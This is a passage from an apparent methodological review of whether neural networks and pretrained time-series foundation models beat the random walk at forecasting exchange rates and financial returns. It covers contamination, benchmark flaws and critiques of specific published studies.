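Ebrahim and colleagues cite two figures to show how serious the problem is. Only about 6% of 401 datasets had never been in any model's training data, and an overlap of 0.1% can change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points. Both figures come from *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025), which traced the datasets behind 22 published models. The first figure is the paper's own count and includes datasets that developers used only for training, as well as those they used for testing.

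The second figure comes from a 2024 experiment by Taha Aksu and colleagues. They trained Moirai on a new collection that excluded their test data and compared it with an older version whose training data included 0.1% of the test data. The older version's error was 8 points lower at short horizons, 15 points lower at medium horizons and 29 points lower at long horizons. The gap was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest.

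These gaps are weaker evidence than they appear. The two versions were trained on different collections, so the overlap was not the only difference between them. Two of the twelve long-horizon comparisons account for more than half of the 29-point average. In Meyer and colleagues' table, six pairs of errors appear twice under different datasets and horizons, which looks like a copying mistake. None of the table's datasets is financial.

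Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, directly measured the effect of overlap between training and test data and found it small. They took 299 stretches of daily rainfall that they had matched value by value with Chronos's training files, and 300 stretches from nearby gauges whose records were not in the files. Chronos's forecasts were slightly worse for the stretches in its training files than for the others. After adjusting for the difficulty of each stretch, Yang and colleagues put the largest advantage from overlap consistent with the data at 5% to 6% of the model's training loss.

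They also explain that the effect might be small because Chronos had, by their estimate, seen each day of the rainfall records only about once. When they planted copies of a series in the training data of several models, most needed between 8 and 80 exposures before their forecasts of it improved detectably, and Moirai showed no effect after 320.

This is reassuring for benchmarks on which models differ by 20%, but a limit of 5% is too loose for exchange rates. The network of Filippou and colleagues reduced the RMSE by less than 1%, so even a small leak could produce a gain of that size. Percentages of training loss and RMSE are not directly comparable, but the limit does not rule this out.

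Leakage can also happen when the model was not trained on the test series. Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small transformer on seven stock indices and some non-financial data. The index data ended in December 2019, before the pandemic, for one version and in December 2020 for the other. Both versions forecast the S&P 500 for 2020, which neither had trained on. Up to 1 May, the version trained on data from the crash in other countries had a mean absolute error of 190 index points, against 217 for the other. Afterwards the two were equally accurate.

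Currencies are open to the same leak, because many of them move together against the dollar.

### Series the models cannot have seen

One way to rule out memorisation is to generate new test data. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series of 24 to 200 observations each from nine known processes, and used every method to forecast the next twelve values. The series did not exist when Google trained TimesFM-3, so the model could not have memorised them. However, its training data include artificial series, so it may have been trained on similar ones.

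Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods were more accurate overall. For any given process and series length, the average error of TimesFM-3 was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one case. The classical methods did worst on seasonal series with only two years of monthly data, where the automatic methods chose models without a season. With four or more years of data, automatic ARIMA, a standard method that selects a linear model of past values and errors, was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal series generated by the kind of model ARIMA fits.

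Pretraining therefore helps on short series, but the advantage comes from recognising patterns such as seasonality. None of the nine processes was a plain random walk. Running a pretrained model on simulated random walks would show directly how much its forecasts move when there is no pattern to predict.

The other remedy is to wait for new data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested thirteen methods on observations from 1 January 2026 onwards. The six pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series. Their largest gain over the best classical method was 28%, on weekly Wikipedia page views. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that page views make up most of TimesFM's training data, so a later test period rules out memorised values but not familiarity with that kind of series.

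On 29 daily exchange rates, forecast up to 14 steps ahead, they found no significant difference between any of the methods. These are some of the errors, scaled by past changes in each series:

| Method | Mean absolute scaled error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.390 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 2.400 |
| Seasonal no-change, seven steps | 2.405 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.418 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 2.517 |
| Boosted trees | 3.227 |

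The simple benchmark repeated the values from seven steps earlier, not the last value. On a random walk, its average absolute error over 14 steps is about 22% larger than the no-change forecast's, so the pretrained models only tied with a weak benchmark. But all the forecasts started on the same date, so one common movement in early January could have decided the result.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also state that every model was published before the test period, but TimesFM-3 came out eight months after the period began. It probably had not seen the test data, because its documented web data end in 2023, but this cannot be established from its release date.

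### Six models on index futures

The most carefully controlled test so far is Upadhyay's (2026) *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, which tested Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. Upadhyay tested a sixth model, Kronos, in separate experiments. Its developers trained it on more than 12 billion price records because, as they write in *Kronos*, general models often did worse on such data than networks without pretraining.

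Upadhyay wrote down the analysis plan and the definition of success before scoring the main test data. Each of the five common models received the last 400 one-minute observations and forecast the change in price over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes. The inputs took four forms: prices, returns, returns scaled by recent volatility, and prices sampled after a fixed amount of trading instead of at fixed time intervals. Five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets make 160 combinations. A combination counted as a win if its MAE ratio was at most 0.995 and its 95% interval lay entirely below 1.

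The main test used a blind set covering January 2025 to spring 2026, which Upadhyay scored on a single day in November 2026. None of the 160 combinations beat the random walk, and each had an interval entirely above 1. Hansen's test of the best combination gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets.

| Input | Combinations | MAE ratio to no change |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 40 | 1.02 to 1.15 |
| Returns, plain or scaled by volatility | 80 | 1.007 to 2.07 |
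| Prices sampled by trading volume | 40 | 1.07 to 139 |

The result was the same over a further 39 trading days in September and October 2026, after every model had been released, with no wins over the random walk in 120 combinations. The plan was a time-stamped file on Upadhyay's own computer, which is weaker than a public registration, but selective reporting is unlikely to explain a result this uniform.

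Most of the loss came from forecasts that moved too much. If errors are roughly normal and the forecasts contain no signal, ratios of 1.02 to 1.15 mean that the forecasts moved 20% to 56% as much as the market. Kronos had a ratio of 1.72 in one of the 30-minute tests, which implies that its forecasts were 1.4 times as variable as the actual moves. Upadhyay measured about 1.5 times. When Upadhyay rescaled each forecast by the factor that worked best on the development data, the best ratios fell to between 0.9965 and 1.002. This removed the loss, but the rescaled forecasts contained almost no information about direction. A ridge regression on the same inputs scored between 0.994 and 1.002.

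### Successes that disappeared under closer testing

The same models looked skilful on several other measures. For example, their forecasts had a correlation above 0.9996 with the price level, but the no-change forecast had a higher one. A close fit to the level is misleading because prices usually change little from one period to the next, so any forecast near the last price will fit well.

Upadhyay found a rank correlation of +0.19 between Kronos's forecasts and the outcomes when calculating it separately for each day and averaging over days, but −0.03 when calculating it over all days together. A rule that always forecasts that the price will return to its recent average scored higher than Kronos on the daily measure, with +0.35 at 30 minutes and +0.60 at 120 minutes.

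The daily measure rewards this rule even on a random walk. The rule forecasts its largest rises when the price is low, and the lowest price of a day is by definition followed only by higher ones that day. Nobody knows at the time that a price will turn out to be the day's lowest. Upadhyay proves a simple case. Suppose that n forecasts a day each equal minus the current price, and that the next change has variance σ². The true covariance between forecast and change is zero, but the covariance calculated within the day averages

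σ²(n − 1)/(2n)

which is 0.46σ² for twelve forecasts. When Upadhyay gave the real one-minute returns random signs, the rule still reached about 95% of its score. The same fault would appear in a monthly test that ranked the twelve forecasts for one currency within each calendar year.

At five minutes, Moirai forecast volatility 2% to 3% better than a standard regression on past volatility. But its input had already been scaled by a weighted average of past squared returns, and that average alone beat the regression by 3% to 5%. A daily signal from Kronos carried over to the blind set, with a rank correlation of +0.12 for the Nasdaq, but trading on it earned $4,682, compared with $13,587 for holding the contract. The correlation disappeared in the later data.

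### How much signal the models could find

A negative result means little if the models or the test could not have detected a signal, so Upadhyay built artificial series to check. The series used the sizes of real one-minute moves, but each move repeated the previous direction with a chosen probability. The next table gives MAE ratios for a probability of 80%, which creates a far stronger pattern than any in a real market.

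| Forecaster | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the rule | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Ridge regression fitted to such series | 0.94 | – |
| Five pretrained models, one run | 0.95 to 1.00 | – |
| Chronos-2 and TiRex, average of 11 runs | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.07 to 1.12 |

At five minutes, the pretrained models typically recovered a third to a half of the possible gain. At 30 minutes, Chronos-2 and TiRex were worse than the no-change forecast, although a small gain was available. The signal fades quickly because the expected future moves add up to only 1.5 times the latest move, while the noise grows with the square root of the horizon. The ridge regression was trained on the planted rule, whereas the pretrained models had to infer it from 400 observations.

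With 2,000 forecasts, even someone who knew the rule rarely passed the test when moves repeated their direction less than about 60% of the time. The study therefore cannot exclude small effects like those found in monthly currencies, where 53% or 54% directional accuracy would be a good result. It does show that the forecasts, as the models issued them, were less accurate than a forecast of no change.

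Upadhyay reports a similar result for financial returns from Kamil Konat and Grzegorz Sarwas (2026), who found that none of four pretrained models beat the random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments. Upadhyay's summary does not give the forecast horizons, so it is unclear whether the result applies to forecasts one, six or twelve months ahead.

### Daily share returns and training on financial data

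One possible explanation for these failures is that models learn little about markets from page views and electricity use. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025; figures here are from the November 2026 version) tested this in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, using daily share returns from 94 countries over 34 years. They compared zero-shot forecasts, fine-tuned models and models of the same design trained from scratch on financial data. They trained a new model in the last group every year, using only data up to that year, which prevents leakage.

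The table gives the out-of-sample R² of the large version of Chronos on American shares, by the number of past days it received.

| Days of history | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −46.9% | −17.0% |
| 21 | −23.8% | −2.3% |
| 252 | −2.5% | −1.9% |
| 512 | −1.4% | −1.9% |

Assuming the zero-shot forecasts were unrelated to the returns, they varied 68% as much as the returns with five days of history and 12% as much with 512 days. A longer history therefore made the forecasts flatter and less inaccurate. The strongest conventional model was CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its R² was between −0.25% and −0.03%, so it was slightly less accurate than the benchmark.

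Rahimikia and colleagues also measured how well the forecasts ranked shares, by buying those with the highest forecasts and selling those with the lowest every day. With 512 days of history and before trading costs, the Sharpe ratio was 2.9 for zero-shot Chronos, 5.4 for Chronos trained on financial data and 6.4 for CatBoost. Fine-tuned Chronos never got above 0.07. A small TimesFM trained on returns and company characteristics from around the world reached 7.6, but adding artificial series to the training data gave comparable gains, so the amount and variety of data may matter as much as its financial content.

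Trading costs remove much of the models' profit. Some models still had a positive Sharpe ratio with a cost of 0.2% on positions, but at 0.4% every model in the cost tables had a negative one. FinText, the project's model download page, describes large gains in accuracy and portfolio returns from training on financial data. The current version of the study concludes more cautiously that the pretrained models do not consistently beat strong conventional methods.

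Claims for other financial models need the same check. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *FinCast* that a model with a billion weights achieved average error reductions of 20% and 23% against leading forecasting methods. If a rival's RMSE is 1.4 times that of the no-change forecast, a model that cuts it by 20% is still worse than the no-change forecast, with an RMSE 1.12 times as large.

Pretrained models do better when the series is predictable. Brini used nine of them to forecast volatility one, five and 22 trading days ahead for 50 shares, currencies and futures. Volatility returns slowly to its average, so its past values help to forecast it. Even so, six of the nine models never beat a standard regression on past volatility. Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest of the nine with under a million weights, beat the regression at every horizon, and its advantage at one day was 1.6%.

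### Monthly evidence

Most of this evidence covers forecasts minutes, days or a few weeks ahead, and it may not apply to a year. Slow influences such as differences in interest rates matter more over twelve months than over one day, but a model given only past exchange rates cannot use them. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 accept other variables as inputs, so a monthly test of either model should include interest rates.

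The monthly tests mostly do not measure whether these models beat a random walk. *Foundation or Formula?* also covers 101 monthly American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the models' documented training data, and finds TimesFM-3 about as accurate as classical methods. Those 18 months contain only one full, non-overlapping twelve-month period. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) reports the RMSE of one-month forecasts as a ratio to that of its own benchmark. For housing series, the median ratio was 0.92 for TimesFM and 0.94 for a conventional model that summarises many series in a few factors. For consumption, orders and inventories, the medians were 1.04 and 0.97 respectively, so the conventional model was more consistent.

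*The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026) compares 17 methods, including the no-change forecast, for predicting monthly crop prices up to twelve months ahead. But it ranks them by average error over each twelve-month path, so the ranking doesn't separate short horizons from long ones.

Waiting for new data will not settle the matter at these horizons. By the end of November 2026, only three one-month outcomes and no six-month outcomes had occurred since TimesFM-3's release. A Clark–West test needs about 270 months of data for an even chance of detecting a predictable share of 1%, and by then the model would be more than 22 years old.

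A better approach is to build a model for each past forecast date without using later information. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, first trained a network with one million weights on about ten million artificial series. For each forecast date, they then fine-tuned it on series simulated from economic models estimated only on data published by that date. Each fine-tuning run takes nine minutes, so they could repeat it for dates spanning four decades.

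Their model beat a regression on the previous value for about 80% of combinations of series and horizon, with horizons from one to twelve months, and matched or beat Chronos-2. When monthly changes are unpredictable and have no drift, that regression is easier to beat than the no-change forecast, because estimating its two coefficients from ten years of data raises its RMSE about 0.8% above that of no change. A model with no skill could therefore beat it by forecasting no change. Running the same procedure on month-end exchange rates, and comparing its errors at one, six and twelve months with those of a no-change forecast from the last daily rate, would test a pretrained model on decades of clean data.

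## Checking a published claim that a network beat the random walk

Few readers can rerun a network's test, but they can usually find the common faults in a paper's text and tables. The checks start with the benchmark because every other score depends on it.

1. Which no-change forecast did the authors use? It should be the last value known on the forecast date. The signs of trouble are a "random walk" without a formula, a benchmark based on monthly averages, or a benchmark that repeats the last change. To check for the last of these, find a model that forecasts nearly the same change every time. If its squared error is about half the benchmark's, the benchmark repeats the last change.
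2. What did the network forecast? Be suspicious if the main score measures the fit to the price level, or if the authors report directional accuracy without the share of rises.
3. Who chose the settings, and on what data? Look for settings "chosen by out-of-sample loss", a validation period that is also the test period, or a "best" input length that the authors found in their results table.
4. How many separate spans does the test contain? Divide the length of the test by the horizon. A handful of spans is too few, and a number of forecasts larger than the number of dates means that the authors pooled several series.
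5. Which significance test did they use? It is a bad sign if the test treats overlapping forecasts, or several currencies in the same month, as independent. So is a test statistic that favours the model when the error ratio favours the benchmark.
6. How many models did they try? Multiply the models by the input sets, window lengths and series in the tables. One winner among a hundred results means little if the authors made no allowance for the search.
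7. Are the code and data public? If they are available only "on request", the reader can still look for identical rows, contradictions between text and tables, and impossible numbers.

### Ten currencies, one month ahead

Pfahler (2021), in *Exchange Rate Forecasting with Advanced Machine Learning Methods*, forecast ten currencies against the dollar using monthly data from March 1973 to December 2014. The inputs were price levels, interest rates, money supplies, incomes, and 0/1 indicators for the currency, the calendar month and the year. Pfahler compared a network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 units to XGBoost, a program that builds boosted decision trees.

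The benchmark and the target are sound. The rates are month-end values and the models forecast the change, so the no-change forecast is the right benchmark. Yuan cites Pfahler's study for large gains, but Pfahler found no convincing improvement in forecasting the size of changes. The network's RMSE ratio was below 1 in 35 of 80 cases. Without the month and year indicators, the ratio was always between 0.995 and 1.008.

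The network did better on direction, with an accuracy of up to 57%, but the gain disappeared when Pfahler removed the month and year indicators. A network that received only the indicators did about as well as those that also received economic data. Pfahler suggests that the influence of economic variables may change over time, and that the indicators help the network capture this.

The choice of settings offers a simpler explanation. Pfahler chose them one after another by how much they reduced the loss on the final third of the data, which served as both the test set and the validation set. Training stopped when the validation error stopped improving, so the stopping point probably depended on the test data too. The connections between the two hidden layers alone have 500,000 weights, and the training data contain only about 3,000 monthly changes, so it is easy to find settings that fit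 the test data by chance.

The year indicators make this worse. If the test years come after the training years, the indicators for the test years are always 0 in training, so their weights keep their random starting values. These weights then shift the forecasts for each test year by an arbitrary amount, and selecting on test error favors shifts that happen to have the right sign.

The XGBoost tables contain a further warning. The rows for the Australian, Canadian, Swiss, Japanese and Swedish currencies are identical to four decimal places, and so are the rows for the mark and the lira. Different currencies cannot give the same errors, so these rows probably describe the same test. The error rates support this. Every rate printed for the yen is a whole number divided by 974, but a third of the yen's 500 months is only about 165. Working backwards in the same way gives the number of forecasts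 behind each group of rows:

| Currencies | Forecasts implied by the error rates | Network's directional accuracy with indicators | Without indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Sweden | 974 | 53–57% | 47% |
| Germany, Italy | 956 | 50% | 50% |
| Denmark | 902 | 56% | 47% |
| France | 836 | 52% | 51% |
| Portugal | 596 | 54% | 49% |

The accuracies are for networks with all the economic variables. Six of the ten currencies still existed in the test period, after the launch of the euro, and six times 165 is 990, close to 974. The row for the yen therefore seems to cover all six. If so, the ten rows contain at most five different tests, and the five networks in the first row are repeated runs on the same data. The spread from 53% to 57% would then come largely from their random starting weights.

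Pooling also makes the results look more significant than they are. The Diebold–Mariano statistic for the Canadian dollar is 4.6 in absolute value, which is what the formula gives for 974 independent forecasts with an accuracy of 57.3%. If the six currencies always moved together against the dollar, there would be only about 165 independent forecasts and the statistic would be 1.9. The correct value is somewhere between 1.9 and 4.6.

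Information may also leak between currencies. Pfahler writes that the training set for each currency contains the first 67% of its months. The mark's data end with the euro's launch, so its test period would run from about mid-1990 to 1998. The yen's training period would run to early 2001 and cover all of the mark's test period. A network trained on both currencies could learn from the yen that the dollar fell in a given year, then use the year indicator to forecast the mark.

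However, the evidence suggests this did not happen. A leak would have helped the network forecast the currencies that the euro replaced, because their tests fall inside the training period of the others, but the network had no skill for the mark or the lira. The numbers of forecasts also fit a single cut-off date for all the currencies in each run. Only the code could confirm this, and Pfahler links to the data but not the code.

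A steady trend may explain part of the gain in directional accuracy. Without the indicators, the error rate is exactly 0.537 in four cases, across three currencies. Networks that always forecast the same direction would produce this repetition. Always forecasting the opposite direction would then have been right 53.7% of the time, which accounts for much of the network's apparent skill.

The tables also have errors that a reader can correct without the code:

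- The notes under the RMSE tables for both models describe a ratio above 1 as a win for the model, while the text treats it as a loss. The text is right, because the largest ratios come with large positive Diebold–Mariano statistics, and in the direction tables a negative statistic goes with an accuracy above 50%.
- The text states that XGBoost never had a ratio below 1, but the table has nine.
- In 13 of the 40 network results without indicators, the Diebold–Mariano statistic and the RMSE ratio favour different forecasts. This cannot happen if both use squared errors on the same data.
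- One column headed as an error rate seems to contain accuracies. For Portugal it gives 0.5503 next to a statistic of −2.4682, and another table gives the same statistic next to 0.4497.

Pfahler published 360 results without adjusting for how many there were. The finding that the network only tied the random walk in forecasting the size of changes is still believable, because choosing settings on the test data would have helped the network, and it still did not win. The finding that the network beat the random walk in forecasting the direction of changes needs a new test with settings fixed in advance.

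### Daily returns on three currencies

In *EXFormer*, Liu, Ślepaczuk and Tang (2025) present a transformer that forecasts the next day's return on the euro, yen and pound against the dollar. The model compares short stretches of the data instead of single days and gives each of its 28 input series a weight that changes daily. Using data from May 2010 to August 2024, they report that it beats the random walk for all three currencies and earns 18% to 26% before costs in a trading test.

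Much of the design is good. Liu and colleagues split the data by date, using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and scaled the inputs with training data only. They forecast returns, published the ranges of settings they searched, showed the results for every input length, and repeated the trading test with costs included.

The problem is the benchmark, which is almost certainly a random walk in returns, not in exchange rates. The paper reports each model's mean squared error as a percentage of the random walk's. Of its 150 results, 140 are below 100%, and many are close to 50%. No model can halve the squared error of a true no-change forecast of daily exchange rates, but a forecast of zero return has about half the squared error of one that repeats yesterday's return. The random walk in the paper's trading test also follows the sign of yesterday's return.

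The rival models' results can be used to estimate the random walk's score, which is the correct comparison. Several of these models earned exactly as much as buying and holding the currency, or as always selling it, so they must have forecast the same direction every day. Their forecasts were nearly constant, and a forecast of zero would score almost the same. The table shows the results for inputs of 15 days.

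| Exchange rate | EXFormer's score | Best score of a rival that always forecast the same direction | EXFormer's approximate RMSE ratio to no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro/dollar | 71.5 | 48.3 | 1.22 |
| Dollar/yen | 55.0 | 55.6 | 0.995 |
| Pound/dollar | 48.7 | 49.0 | 0.997 |

For the euro, EXFormer was much less accurate than a no-change forecast, and with the other input lengths its RMSE ratio was between 1.18 and 1.42. For the yen and the pound, it beat the no-change forecast by less than 1%. The test period has about 360 days, too few to tell a gain of that size from chance. Across all currencies and input lengths, EXFormer had the lowest squared error of the ten models in only 5 of 15 cases.

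The Clark–West statistics, most of them between 5 and 10, don't change this. A linear model of past returns, one of the simplest competing models, had a squared error 11% larger than the benchmark's on the pound, yet its statistic was 9.2.

EXFormer forecast the yen's direction correctly on 57% to 60% of days, against 49% for the benchmark. But some rival models always forecast the same direction and were right on only 41.3% of days, so always forecasting the opposite direction would have been right on about 58.7%. EXFormer's best result is about one point better, with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

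Liu and colleagues chose EXFormer's 15-day input length using trading results on the test data, which undermines an otherwise sound data split. With that input length, EXFormer earned 18.6% on the euro, 25.8% on the yen and 18.4% on the pound before costs. With the other four, it earned an average of 4.8%, 6.3% and 5.3%. The lower figures are a better starting point for estimating what it would have earned without hindsight.

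For the 15-day input, the text gives Sharpe ratios after costs of 1.4, 2.0 and 1.9, but these are the table's Sortino ratios, which divide the return by the volatility of losses only. The Sharpe ratios are 0.9, 1.5 and 1.0. Over 360 days, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.8, so even the chosen input length gives no clear evidence of profit.

The competing networks may also have been weaker than they needed to be. For the euro, all seven have the same learning rate, dropout rate and batch size at every input length, while EXFormer has its own settings. Seven separate searches over a continuous range of learning rates would be unlikely to choose the same value. Liu and colleagues offer the data on request. The data end in August 2024, so they could have tested the model on more than a year of new exchange rates before they published.

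### The exchange-rate dataset in machine-learning papers

Many machine-learning researchers test new forecasting networks on the same collection of datasets, which includes a set of daily exchange rates for eight countries, usually called "Exchange" or "Exchange-Rate". The networks forecast paths of 96, 192, 336 and 720 days, and the score is the mean squared error over every day of the path, after scaling.

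Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, added a forecast that repeats the last value, and it beat all five transformers they tested. The table compares it with FEDformer, the best of the five, and with DLinear, a linear model that forecasts the trend and the remainder separately. The last column gives the number of separate paths that fit into the test period.

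| Horizon | Squared error, last value repeated | Squared error, FEDformer | RMSE ratio, FEDformer | RMSE ratio, DLinear | Separate test spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 days | 0.081 | 0.148 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 15 |
| 192 days | 0.167 | 0.271 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 7 |
| 336 days | 0.305 | 0.460 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 720 days | 0.823 | 1.195 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 2 |

Zeng and colleagues think the transformers mistook sudden changes in the training data for trends. Repeating the last value did badly on electricity use and traffic, which have important daily and weekly patterns, so this dataset is unusual in the collection.

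DLinear's win at 720 days is the only large gain over the no-change forecast, and it depends on two separate spans. The exchange rates also seem to have trended during the test, which would favor a model that extends trends. On a random walk, the no-change forecast's average squared error over a 720-day path should be about 7.4 times that over a 96-day path, but here it was ten times. The no-change forecast also had a lower mean absolute error than DLinear at the three shorter horizons.

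*One Step Closer to Ground Truth* (2026) lists 1,422 test samples, which matches the number of 96-day paths, one starting each day, that fit in the last fifth of 7,588 days. It dates the data from 1990 to 2016, but those 27 years have about 7,000 weekdays and 9,900 calendar days, and 7,588 matches neither. Finding out which events fall in the test period therefore requires checking the dates in the file.

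*ETSformer* (2022) later reported an average improvement of 39.8% over the best rival on the same exchange-rate dataset and presented this as evidence of skill at forecasting trends. Its rivals included Autoformer, an earlier transformer. Zeng and colleagues found that repeating the last value improves on Autoformer by 47% on average. *Lightweight and Data-Efficient Multivariate Time Series Forecasting using Residual-Stacked Gaussian (RS-GLinear) Architecture* (2025) also reported large gains on the dataset over Autoformer and three other early transformers.

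*TimeExpert* (2025) reports a squared error of 0.344 and calls it a notable improvement over two recent networks, which scored 0.352 and 0.360. The no-change forecast, which repeats the last value, has four errors that also average 0.344. If both figures come from the standard test period, the new network only tied with the no-change forecast, and the other two networks did worse.

A ranking on this dataset therefore mostly shows which networks add the least error to a forecast that repeats the last value. This is useful because a network that forecasts false trends in exchange rates may do so elsewhere. *Compositional Spectral Prompts for LLM-based Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses the dataset to test robustness when there is no strong seasonal pattern. But first place is evidence of forecasting skill only if the table includes the repeated last value and the network beats it.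 Small differences between networks can also have other causes, and the position paper *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) warns that gains may come from how researchers set up the rival models.

The dataset also can't be used to tell whether networks forecast well at one, six or twelve months, because each score is an average over a whole forecast path and there are too few non-overlapping periods at the longest horizons.

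### What a clean result looks like

In Sitaula and Opitz's S&P 500 study, the network failed to beat the random walk in a careful test. They chose the settings on the last 10% of the training period and reported the average and spread of all the runs instead of the best one. They also estimated that two common shortcuts, smoothing the actual prices and reporting only the best run, would have cut the RMSE from about 55 index points to about 34. Without a no-change forecast for comparison, a reader would mistake this drop for a large gain in accuracy.

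Even a well-run test that finds no gain over the random walk has limits. With 966 days of data, a Diebold–Mariano test has only a 50% chance of detecting a predictable share of 1.1%, so the study cannot rule out smaller effects. It also covers only networks that forecast the level of the index one day ahead. Testing the networks on artificial data with a known pattern, as Upadhyay did for pretrained models, would strengthen a negative result by showing whether they could have found a signal.

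A clean success would probably be modest, with an RMSE ratio of perhaps 0.99 against the last daily rate at a one-month horizon. The authors would have fixed the network, its inputs and the number of runs before scoring the test, and they would publish the code, the data and every forecast. The average of the runs would pass the Clark–West test after a correction for every model tried, and its average squared error would be lower than the no-change forecast's. The gain would build up over several separate periods and hold under a change of base currency. Another team would then run the same program on months that came after the authors wrote it.

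That last step is slow, because a network with a one-month RMSE ratio of 0.99 on a single currency needs more than a decade of new data to have an even chance of passing the Clark–West test.
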